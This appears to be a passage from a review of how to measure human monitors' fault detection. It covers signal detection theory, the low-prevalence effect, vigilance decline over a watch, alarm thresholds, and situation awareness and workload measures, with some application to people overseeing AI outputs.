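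But Wolfe and colleagues suspected that people missed targets because they stopped searching too soon. After many images without a target, people were giving up in less time than it usually takes to find one. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed that people often saw the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. When 2% of the displays contained a tool, those who couldn't correct themselves missed 31% of the tools, compared with 10% for those who could.

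The search in that experiment was easy. People answered in under three seconds on average, and false-alarm rates were below 1%. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, and the effect remained even when people could call a bag back. Hasty key presses therefore explain some misses in fast, simple tasks, but not the whole effect.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found evidence that people both raise their criterion and give up early when targets are rare. They gradually raised and lowered the share of images with a target over 1,000 trials. As targets became rarer, people demanded more evidence and answered "no target" sooner, but their d′ did not change. When 98% of the images contained a target, people raised more false alarms, as would be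 expected with a lower criterion.

The largest synthesis so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), also found that the criterion was much higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, the difference in criterion was 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 usually counts as large. This may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

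The rise in the criterion was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Many people who monitor systems at work seldom find out about their misses, so experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem they face. On the other hand, most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%, although many industrial faults are that rare.

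The calculated criterion can rise because people didn't look at the target, even if they are no less willing to report it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of faults and reports 10% of sound actions, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. The monitor then stops looking at 30% of the actions and lets them through. The hit rate falls to 63% and the false-alarm rate to 7%, so d′ drops to 1.81 and *c* rises to 0.57. Yet the monitor is still as able and willing to report a fault in any action they look at. Becker and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of rare targets, which found that in 76% of misses people had never looked at the target. An assessor who finds a high *c* should therefore check where the person looked before telling them to report more readily.

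### Does the effect occur in continuous monitoring?

Airport screeners and radiologists can study a still image until they choose to move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with experiments on sustained attention, where signals are brief. Someone watching a changing process has no still image to move on from, so moving on too early shouldn't be a problem.

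Becker and colleagues designed their moving display to test this. Shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, and people pressed a key only when they saw the target. The 193 people whose data they analysed found 48% of targets when targets appeared in 40% of the six-second periods, and 44% when they appeared in 10%. The drop was about the same for still and moving displays. Becker and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, an object has to stand out more before people examine it.

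That explanation is plausible but untested, because the participants worked online without eye tracking and may have looked away from the screen. The effect was also small, but the experiment is closer to monitoring than a baggage search is, and it gives employers no reason to assume that people watching a live process are immune to it.

People can miss rare kinds of fault even when faults are common overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An assessor should therefore give a separate score for any kind of fault that is both rare and dangerous.

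The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection of rare targets. This also increased false alarms, so people had probably lowered their criterion for reporting a target rather than become better at recognising targets.

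### Watching behind an alarm

Many people who monitor a process don't watch it directly all the time, because an alarm does it for them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, call such a person an alerted monitor and use signal detection theory to analyse the person and the alarm together. The alarm compares the readings with what its designers expected in normal and abnormal conditions, so it has its own sensitivity and cut-off. The person then has to judge whatever it flags.

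Moving the alarm's cut-off changes the person's job. The last two columns of the cut-off table show what an alarm with Ana's d′ of 2.49 would pass on to the person. At a cut-off of 0.92, 17% of its flags are real faults, but 19 of the 50 faults never produce a flag. At −0.65, only one fault is missed, but the person has to find the other 49 among about 2,800 flags, where faults are as rare as the targets in many low-prevalence experiments.

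Suppose a person with a d′ of 2 checks only the alarm's flags and judges each one on evidence independent of the alarm's. Suppose also that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and that the person uses the best cut-off for each set of flags.

| Alarm's cut-off | Flags to review | Faults among them | Faults the pair catches | False alarms left | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
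| 0.92 | 180 | 31 | 30 | 58 | 460 |
| 0.40 | 540 | 40 | 36 | 111 | 400 |
| −0.65 | 2,800 | 49 | 33 | 177 | 510 |

A cut-off of 0.92 would be best if the alarm worked alone, but the alarm and the person together do better at 0.40 because the person can reject many of the extra false alarms. At −0.65 the alarm flags nine more faults than at 0.40, but together they catch three fewer. Real faults are so rare among the flags at this setting that the person rightly demands more evidence before accepting one, and so dismisses some of the real ones.

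An engineer therefore needs to know how the reviewer will respond to the alarm in order to set its threshold well. The calculation probably understates the harm from too many flags, since its hypothetical reviewer never tires or runs out of time. Real reviewers also use an alarm's information less efficiently. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a tendency to disregard the advice of imperfect aids even when it could help. The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the reviewer have independent evidence. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the reviewer adds much less.

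### Unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, and ask how the task, the system and the person may affect an overseer's sensitivity to errors and readiness to report them. For example, a hurried overseer may be less able to tell good outputs from bad, while one who expects trouble for delaying a decision may notice a bad output but not report it.

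The theory is easy to apply to inaccuracy when someone can later find out the right answer. For example, a further examination may establish whether a patient who had a brain scan was bleeding. Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can apply the theory to unfairness. A hiring system that recommends 30% of men and 20% of women fails a standard of equal selection rates, but it may meet a standard of equal treatment for equally qualified applicants if the two groups differ in their qualifications. Flagging the system would then be a hit under the first standard and a false alarm under the second.

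A single unfair output may also look normal. Suppose the system scores women five points lower than equally qualified men on a 100-point scale. Scores also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 15 points among equally qualified applicants. A hiring manager who sees a woman's score of 68 can't tell whether it should have been 73. At best, the manager's d′ for a single score is 5/15, or 0.33. A manager who flagged 5% of fair scores would catch only about 9% of the unfair ones.

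Comparing the average scores of 200 women and 200 equally qualified men makes the fault much easier to detect. The averages still differ by five points, but the standard error of the difference is only 15 × √(2/200), or 1.5 points, so d′ rises to 3.3. Training the hiring manager to be more alert would help little, because an individual case doesn't contain the necessary evidence. The organisation should make the technician who compares groups responsible for finding this fault, and shouldn't blame the manager for missing it.

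### When the counts are unreliable

Both formulas assume that the two curves have the same width. In practice, some faults are obvious and others subtle, so the curve for faults may well be wider. Ana's d′ would then change whenever she moved her cut-off, even if her eyesight and knowledge stayed the same. An assessor can check for this by asking her to rate her confidence in each answer, treating each confidence level as a separate cut-off, and calculating d′ for each one.

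Continuous processes cause a more basic problem, because nobody can count the occasions on which nothing went wrong. Suppose a pilot catches 80% of faults and raises six false alarms in an hour. If the assessor divides the hour into one-minute periods, the false-alarm rate is about 6/60 and d′ is 2.1. With ten-second periods d′ is 3.0, and with one-second periods it is 3.8, although the pilot has done nothing differently. Becker and colleagues divided their moving display into six-second periods that participants couldn't see, which made it comparable with still displays shown for six seconds. An assessor who has no such comparison to set the length should choose one in advance and use it for everyone, or report the hit rate alongside false alarms per hour.

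Very cautious monitors may raise no false alarms at all, and d′ then has no finite value because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A perfect hit rate causes the same problem because *z*(1) is plus infinity. Caruso and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of events behind the rate. A monitor who catches all ten faults and raises no false alarms in 200 sound actions gets a corrected hit rate of 0.95, a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.0025, and a d′ of about 4.5. With no false alarms in 2,000 sound actions, d′ would be about 5.1. The corrected result therefore depends partly on how long the test was.

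Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that if a monitor's hit rate falls while their false alarms stay at zero, an assessor can't tell whether sensitivity fell or the criterion rose. Lower sensitivity would normally increase false alarms and a higher criterion would reduce them, but they can't fall below zero. This is a particular problem when studying how detection changes over a watch. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest changing the instructions, rewards or frequency of targets so that people raise more false alarms. That works in a laboratory, but an airline could hardly encourage false alarms from pilots on passenger flights.

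Experts sometimes disagree about whether an event was a fault. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, object that the ordinary theory puts every event into one of two categories. In their version, an event is a fault to some degree, *s*, and a monitor reports it to some degree, *r*, both between 0 and 1. The event counts as a hit to the degree min(*s*, *r*), a miss to the degree max(*s* − *r*, 0) and a false alarm to the degree max(*r* − *s*, 0). If three out of five reviewers consider a coding agent's edit a fault, *s* might be 0.6. A monitor who firmly reports the edit (*r* = 1) then scores 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm.

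This is fairer than treating a split vote as certain, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers were right. All five may have misunderstood what the user wanted. It would often be better to ask the user, or to leave the disputed cases out of the score and report how many there were.

### When to measure time instead

The ordinary formulas count a report as a hit even when it comes too late to help. In the landing example, if the nose doesn't rise at 50 feet, a pilot who reports it six seconds later scores a hit, although the aircraft has already struck the runway. An assessor should count a report as a hit only if it leaves enough time to act, and should take that time limit from the task table.

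Even a prompt report may achieve nothing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing AI needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A high d′ is evidence of some of the knowledge, but not of the power to intervene, which depends on things like a working stop button.

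Detection latency is the better measure when nearly everyone catches the fault eventually and the damage grows with every second. After the throttle failure, all the crews in a simulator might notice the falling airspeed before the stall warning. Their hit rates would be identical, but a crew that reacted after four seconds would have lost four knots and one that reacted after 15 seconds would have lost 15. Measuring latency also doesn't require counting the occasions when nothing went wrong.

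Detection latency is hard to summarize because a missed fault has no latency. Suppose a crew catches three of five faults, after 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and misses the other two. The average for the caught faults is 4 seconds, which makes the crew look better than it was because it ignores the misses. The assessor can instead treat each miss as slower than any response and take the median of all five, which is 5 seconds.

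Latency also depends on the pilot's criterion for reporting. A pilot who speaks up at 137 knots will react sooner than one who waits for 130, but will also react to more harmless gusts. An airline that rewarded speed alone would get faster reports and more unnecessary go-arounds, so it needs to count false alarms as well as measure latency.

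## Vigilance: how detection changes during a watch

Vigilance is the ability to stay focused and ready to respond over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer faults, or detect them more slowly, as a watch goes on. A single hit rate or d′ for the whole watch can hide this change. Someone who catches 90% of faults in the first hour and 50% in the second has the same average as someone who catches 70% in both, but only the first person's results give the employer a reason to reconsider the length of the watch.

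Alertness is how ready a person is to respond at a given moment, however long they have been on duty. A warning sound can raise it immediately, and it also varies with the time of day. The psychomotor vigilance task, despite its name, mostly measures alertness. In sessions that typically last ten minutes or less, people press a button as soon as a timer appears, and they don't have to tell a fault from normal operation. Researchers count the responses that take half a second or longer. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, describe the task as remarkably sensitive to lost sleep.

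Fatigue is one possible cause of a decrement. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from monotony, from active fatigue, which comes from prolonged mental effort, and treat sleepiness separately. An operator who starts a night shift short of sleep may show no decrement, missing as many faults in the first ten minutes as in the last ten. Complacency does not require fatigue, because a wide-awake operator can decide in the first minute that the machine hardly needs checking.

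### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. According to *Vigilance*, See's (2014) review for Sandia National Laboratories, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

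For a study published in 1948, Mackworth built a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Occasionally the pointer made a double jump of 0.6 inches, which was the signal for the participant to press a key. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo reports about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, no more than 1% of the movements were signals.

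Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection fell sharply after the first half-hour, by about 10% according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and stayed low. Detection recovered fully after the break.

In another condition, participants watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their detection overall, but the message sharply improved it. Mackworth also told some participants that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, when they should expect more signals. This had no effect.

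Shalev concludes that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. This is hard to accept as stated, because people who improved as soon as a telephone message encouraged them must still have been able to see the jumps. But one message shows only that a decline can be reversed for a while, not that an employer could prevent it with repeated messages.

### Building a vigilance test

A standard vigilance test has four features, according to See. It lasts at least half an hour without a break, its signals are weak but clear to anyone expecting them, they come rarely and without warning, and nothing the participant does affects when they come. A designer should check that the signals are clear enough by first giving a short test in which participants know signals are coming. Otherwise, a miss late in the watch may just mean the signal was too faint.

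The length of the scoring periods matters as well as the length of the test. Most of the decline happens within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half in the first 15. A baseline averaged over the first half-hour would therefore include much of the decline. Periods of five or ten minutes are better, but each contains few signals.

The designer also has to choose an event rate and a signal rate. Events are all the things a participant has to judge, and signals are the few that call for a response. With one signal a minute, signals make up 20% of events at five events a minute but only 3.3% at 30. Speeding up the display therefore makes signals a smaller share of events unless the designer adds more signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detected fewer signals at the faster rate even when researchers added signals. Regular timing makes the task easier, because a participant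 who knows that events come every 12 seconds can rest between them.

Signals that last longer are easier to detect, up to about four seconds. Detection also depends on the type of comparison. In a simultaneous comparison, everything needed is on display at once, as when one of two lights is dimmer than the other, or when a pilot checks the airspeed against a marked target. In a successive comparison, the person has to remember what is normal, as when both lights are slightly dimmer than usual, or when a pilot notices that the engines are quieter than before.

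Participants need enough practice for their scores to level off, since learning during the test could conceal a decline. The practice should have the same signal rate as the test. People who practise with more frequent signals may expect too many at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate, which looks like a loss of vigilance. The designer should also vary the order of the signals between participants, so that difficult ones don't all fall late in the watch. The designer should avoid revealing when the test will end, because people often improve when they know it is nearly over.

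One watch is rarely enough to judge whether a person's detection declines. If each period of the watch contains 12 signals, a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 60% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, almost as large as the fall itself. Averaging over four similar watches would halve it to about nine points.

### What a falling hit rate means

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of faults and wrongly reports 5% of normal events as faults early in the watch, but these rates fall to 60% and 2% late in the watch. Sensitivity (d′) falls only from about 2.49 to 2.31, while the criterion (*c*) rises from 0.40 to 0.90. If the criterion had stayed at 0.40, the monitor would still have caught about 77% of faults late in the watch, so the change in criterion accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points lost.

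The same fall in hits means something else if false alarms behave differently:

| Late hits | Late false alarms | Late d′ | Late *c* | Hits if *c* had stayed at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 | 77% |
| 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 71% |
| 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 64% |

Asking for more reports would help the monitor in the top row most, but it would mainly produce more false alarms from the one in the bottom row. An employer who saw only the hit rates would treat all three monitors alike.

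The monitor in the top row may have started out too ready to report faults and adjusted sensibly, or may have become too reluctant. If 2% of events are faults, the early criterion of 0.40 is best if a miss is about 18 times as bad as a false alarm, and the later criterion of 0.90 is best if a miss is about six times as bad. The assessor can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

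### Does sensitivity really fall?

Psychologists have disagreed about why people detect fewer signals during a watch since they first applied signal detection theory to vigilance. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report signals as a watch goes on. The same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell in people watching for a brief pause in a moving clock hand.

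In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile such results. He played people sounds at 15 or 30 a minute, keeping the share of signals the same. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, a simultaneous comparison. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than the standard one, a successive comparison. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but d′ fell only when people made successive comparisons at the fast rate. The combination of memory demands and speed seemed to reduce sensitivity, while the criterion rose in almost every condition.

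See and colleagues challenged this in 1995 with a meta-analysis of 42 studies covering 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the conditions, including many with simultaneous comparisons or slow events. The average effect size was 0.71, calculated by dividing each fall in sensitivity by a measure of error that leaves out stable differences between people. A drop in d′ of 0.18, as in the worked example, would produce an effect of about that size if the error were 0.25. An earlier review by John Swets, which Klein and Feltmate quote, put the statistically significant falls in d′ at around 20%.

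Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that such falls in sensitivity may not be real, because participants in modern vigilance tests raise so few false alarms. Suppose a monitor's true d′ stays at 4 while *c* rises from 1 to 1.75. The hit rate falls from 84% to 60%, and the false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 0.01%. With 200 sound events in each period, the assessor will probably record no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces both zeros with 0.25%, so the calculated d′ falls from 3.8 to 3.1 even though the monitor has only become more cautious.

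Thomson and colleagues tested the idea by having people watch a series of words and report those that named four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which people were more likely to report by mistake. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the responses, it fell during the watch. When they used only the responses to the targets and these similar words, the criterion still rose but d′ did not fall.

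The experiment shows how the error can arise, but not that the error explains every earlier result. Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to its theory and method. They also argued that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. Parasuraman's participants, for instance, rated their confidence in each judgement, which gives a better estimate of sensitivity than a few false alarms do.

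McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated sensitivity and the criterion from lapses, moments when a person fails to respond however obvious the signal is. They plotted how often people reported signals of different strengths, early and late in the watch. The curve flattens if sensitivity falls, shifts towards stronger signals if the criterion rises, and levels off lower if people lapse, because they sometimes miss even the strongest signals. They found evidence of all three changes. But when other researchers applied the method to a large set of data from another attention test, what had looked like a loss of sensitivity appeared to be lapses instead.

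An assessor can use the same logic by including some unmistakable faults in a test. If someone catches 98% of these early and 85% late, better displays or different instructions probably won't fully solve the problem. False alarms provide another check. In the worked example, a monitor who ignored a quarter of all events late in the watch would catch 60% of faults but report 3.75% of sound events, not the 2% observed, so lapses alone can't explain the results.

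Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a quicker test, in which people watch a stream of images that mostly last 800 milliseconds and press a key when one lasts 1,120. Detection falls within three minutes, so a researcher can produce the decline several times in one session and collect more data. Existing studies with this test also have few false alarms, so researchers would first have to encourage people to press the key more readily. It is also unclear whether a decline over three minutes is the same as one over half an hour, and Shalev doesn't settle this.

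Klein and Feltmate conclude that a low false-alarm rate and lapses can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but that researchers have no good reason to deny that real losses happen. They recommend repeating the studies of which tasks cause real losses, using methods that avoid these errors. Until someone does, an assessor has better grounds to expect a monitor's criterion to rise than to expect sensitivity to fall.

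### Why people decline

See considers the best-supported explanation to be that attention draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which watching uses up faster than the brain restores them. If so, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and rest should help. A faster event rate does make the decline steeper, and Mackworth's participants recovered after their break. The improvement after the telephone message is harder to explain this way, because the call gave them no rest.

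Nobody has established what the resources are. In brain-imaging studies that See cites, blood flow changes along with performance. Chong and Baldwin object that blood flow shows how much oxygen reaches a part of the brain, not how much the brain uses, and that the brain's total energy use hardly changes when someone does a task. The brain probably doesn't literally run short of energy, although some other strain could build up.

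According to the underload theory, which is almost the opposite, watching is so dull that people's minds wander or they find something else to do. If so, a more varied task should help, and people should sometimes miss obvious signals. The evidence is mixed. In several experiments with between six and 36 sources to watch, Jack Adams and his colleagues found little or no decline over several hours. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, the decline began with the very first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that adding mental work improved detection only up to a low level and made it worse beyond that.

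Other researchers think that people remain able to attend but stop keeping the goal in mind. Ariga and Lleras argued in 2011 that briefly stopping the task and then resuming it renews the goal and can prevent the decline. If so, interruptions, rewards and reminders should help even when the person gets no rest. Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment in which people performed better and kept going longer when good performance earned a reward. A strict version of the resource theory would not predict that result, though a defender could reply that people hold back some effort until they have a reason to use it.

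The criterion can also rise because people learn how rare signals are, which requires none of these theories. On this account, people begin by expecting too many signals and gradually bring their reports into line with the real number. Suppose the monitor in the worked example sees 1,000 events in each period, 20 of them faults. The monitor makes about 65 reports early in the watch, more than three for every fault, and about 32 late in the watch. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this account. Klein and Feltmate think that every explanation contains some truth and that several causes usually operate together.

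### Drivers and drone operators

Driving with partial automation resembles a vigilance test because the driver watches the road while the car handles nearly everything. Greenlee and colleagues (2018) had drivers watch for hazards during a 40-minute trip in a simulated automated car. The drivers detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the trip went on. Chong and Baldwin describe a similar simulator study by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers' pupils gradually shrank, their minds wandered more, and they tended to respond more slowly to sounds. These are signs of passive fatigue, but slower responses to sounds don't show that drivers missed hazards.

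Wohleber and colleagues (2019) gave 131 students a more varied job, supervising four simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours. In one task, software marked the enemy tanks in an image, and the participant either authorised a strike or rejected the software's choice. Friendly tanks looked slightly different from enemy ones. In an easier task, participants counted green diamonds on a map, and the software again suggested an answer. The software was right 60% of the time for some participants and 86.7% for the others. Participants also had five other duties, including answering messages and reporting unidentified aircraft.

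Among participants with the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task stayed steady for 45 minutes, fell for about an hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The fall was smaller with the more reliable software. Accuracy at counting diamonds dipped at times but showed no sustained decline. Participants could see the aircraft approaching the ends of their routes, which may have prompted a final effort.

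Performance declined more on the harder task, as the resource theory predicts, but participants rated their workload well below the middle of the scale, which fits underload better. Complacency doesn't explain the decline, at least if it means accepting more of the software's suggestions, because participants accepted fewer on the tank task as time went on.

These measurements don't show whether sensitivity fell. Wohleber and colleagues scored the percentage of correct decisions, which doesn't separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (*c*). Participants also saw only seven to nine images of each kind every 15 minutes. Accuracy at counting diamonds dropped in the same periods in both groups, so some periods may have contained harder images.

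### From the laboratory to the workplace

Someone who expects a control-room operator to decline because Mackworth's participants did is relying on an argument with these steps:

1. In laboratory tests, people catch fewer signals as time passes.
2. They do so because they have to keep watching for rare signals, not because of something peculiar to the laboratory.
3. A watch at work makes the same demand.
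4. Nothing else at work makes up for the decline.
5. Therefore people at work catch fewer faults as a watch goes on.

Laboratory studies reliably find that detection declines during a watch, although some complex tasks produce little decline. The cause is less certain. If volunteers report less often because they are learning how rare signals are, experienced operators should not show the same decline on every watch. They might instead begin each watch with the high criterion for reporting a signal that volunteers reach only at the end, so a detection rate that stays constant may still be low. In Adams's experiments, detection hardly fell, but people missed many signals throughout.

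Robert Mackie and Peter Hancock doubted that the tests resemble real work. Mackie pointed out in 1987 that people who monitor for a living often get breaks from the task. Hancock argued in 2013 that the decline in detection comes largely from the tests, which bore people and take away their control. Real operators can usually stand up, talk to colleagues, choose what to check and do other jobs, and they have stronger reasons than student volunteers to care about a miss. The nuclear operators had to sort out dozens of changing readings rather than watch a blank clock.

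In 1996, by contrast, the vigilance researcher Joel Warm and his colleagues had argued that automation makes a decline in detection at work more likely, however good the displays are, because it turns people who used to control a machine into people who watch one. They were right about some jobs. See describes sentries who stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting a significant signal, and the driver of a partly automated car on an empty motorway has little to do but look. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay also show that strong motivation doesn't guarantee steady detection.

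Field evidence that detection declines during a watch is mixed. Pigeau and colleagues (1995) added simulated aircraft to the live displays of operators guarding Canadian airspace. Detection did not fall over the watch overall, but it did fall on the midnight shift. Although See calls this entirely consistent with laboratory results, those results would typically suggest a decline by day too. Working at night may have removed whatever prevented one on other shifts.

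See's other examples are less direct. In a realistic ship's bridge simulator, 30 officers reacted more slowly and lapsed more often on a separate vigilance test at the end of a four-hour watch than at the start. This suggests they were tired, but doesn't show that they missed ships. When 42 security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video, about 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third.

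In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review of occupational research that found consistent declines in performance within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. The effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, often exceeded 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that time on the task explains most of the variation in performance, but partial eta squared can't show this because it leaves out other sources of variation, such as lasting differences between people. The effects also vary greatly between studies. For Wohleber's two image tasks, partial eta squared was about 0.13 and 0.18.

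Sharpe and colleagues accept that experience, feedback and the structure of the task can reduce the decline. They apply their argument to people who oversee AI, such as radiologists checking an algorithm's output, because these people now wait for rare mistakes instead of doing the search themselves. This worry is reasonable but not yet based on measurements. A radiologist examines scans one after another, decides on each and controls the pace, which is a different task from waiting for a pointer to jump.

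Employers should therefore assume that detection is likely to decline during quiet, continuous watching, and test for a decline in other monitoring work. The test should compare equally difficult faults early and late in the watch, count false alarms as well as hits, and cover each shift separately. Pigeau and colleagues would have missed the decline if they had tested the airspace operators only by day.

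## Situation awareness, workload, gaze and physiology as indirect measures

An assessor needs dozens of faults to find out whether detection declines during a watch, and a reliable system may not produce that many in a year. Assessors therefore also measure things they can observe at any time, such as what the person monitoring the system knows, how busy that person is, where they look and how fast their heart beats. Assessors hope these measures will show, before a fault occurs, that the person is likely to miss it.

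### Asking what the monitor knows

Endsley's test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the participant questions based on a goal-directed task analysis. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

Suppose the researcher stops the automatic landing after the throttle failure, when the speed has fallen to 137 knots. The researcher asks the pilot what the airspeed is, whether the engines are producing enough thrust to hold it, and how soon the stall warning will sound. The correct answers are 137 knots, no, and 22 seconds. A pilot who gets only the airspeed right has seen the evidence without understanding it, while one who gets even the airspeed wrong may not have looked at it recently. If both pilots went on to miss the failure,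 a hit rate would not distinguish them.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), developed by the psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues, the simulation keeps running and the displays stay on. A signal tells participants that a question is waiting, and they accept it when they have time. The delay before accepting measures workload, and the time taken to answer correctly measures situation awareness. Participants may look up the answer, on the theory that knowing where to find a reading is also a kind of awareness. However, a question about thrust may prompt a pilot to check the thrust display and catch a fault they would otherwise have missed. SAGAT can have the same effect once the simulation restarts, so researchers mix in questions about many other things.

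Endsley and Esin Kiris used questions of this kind in 1995 to study how people return to control after automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide than people who had been working without its help. They also understood the situation less well, although they were about as good at reporting basic facts about it. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to a shift from active to passive information processing. Their experiment linked poor awareness to slow takeovers, but it did not test whether awareness predicts who will notice a failure.

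Monitoring automation seems to reduce situation awareness. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that people's SAGAT scores were about half as high when they monitored automation as when they did the tasks themselves.

It is less clear how much a low score matters. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 243 studies and concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. She rated SAGAT's sensitivity at 94% and SPAM's at 64%, using "sensitivity" to mean how reliably a measure picks up differences between experimental conditions, not d′.

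In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object that Endsley, who invented SAGAT, used statistical significance to select results, which exaggerates the link between awareness and performance. With 20 participants, for example, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An average of only the significant positive results would therefore exceed 0.44 even if the true correlation were 0.2.

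Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. If both were normally distributed, about 58% of the people in the better half for awareness would also be in the better half for performance, compared with 50% by chance. The plausible range for a single result ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some tasks people with better awareness might do slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 87 studies, calls the association moderate. Both syntheses cover task performance in general, which is broader than catching faults.

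### Workload

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also compare the six scales in all 15 possible pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale determines its weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the ratings.

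Suppose an operator on a quiet night shift gives ratings of 20 for mental demand, 5 for physical demand, 10 for time pressure, 30 for performance (where a higher number is worse), 60 for effort and 70 for frustration. The plain average is 32.5, which suggests an easy shift. If, when comparing the scales in pairs, the operator chooses frustration five times, effort four times, mental demand three times, performance twice and time pressure once, the weighted score is 48. The separate ratings are more informative than either total because they show that the operator had little to do but found it effortful and frustrating to keep going.

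The questionnaire comes after the task, so it can't show how busy the operator was at the moment of a miss. A secondary task can measure workload throughout the main job. The researcher asks the operator to press a button whenever a light or tone comes on, while giving the main job priority. Slow presses suggest the main job leaves little attention to spare, but they can also mean the operator is daydreaming. The extra task also changes the job, since it may keep a bored operator alert or distract a busy one.

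Even a perfect measure of workload would be hard to interpret, because people miss faults both when they are too busy and when they have too little to do. In the 1993 complacency experiments, participants caught the failures efficiently when the gauges were their only task but missed many when they also had to steer and manage fuel. With too little to do, a person's thoughts may drift. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 people supervised an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles. About every two minutes, they reported where their attention had been. The share of reports about something unrelated to the task rose from about 30% in the first ten minutes of a session to 47% in the last ten.

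When participants' minds had wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller. Low demand may have let their minds wander, or the task may have seemed undemanding because they had stopped thinking about it. Their minds wandered about as often when the autopilot made mistakes at 7% of the obstacles as when it made them at 40%, which is evidence against complacency about a reliable machine as the cause.

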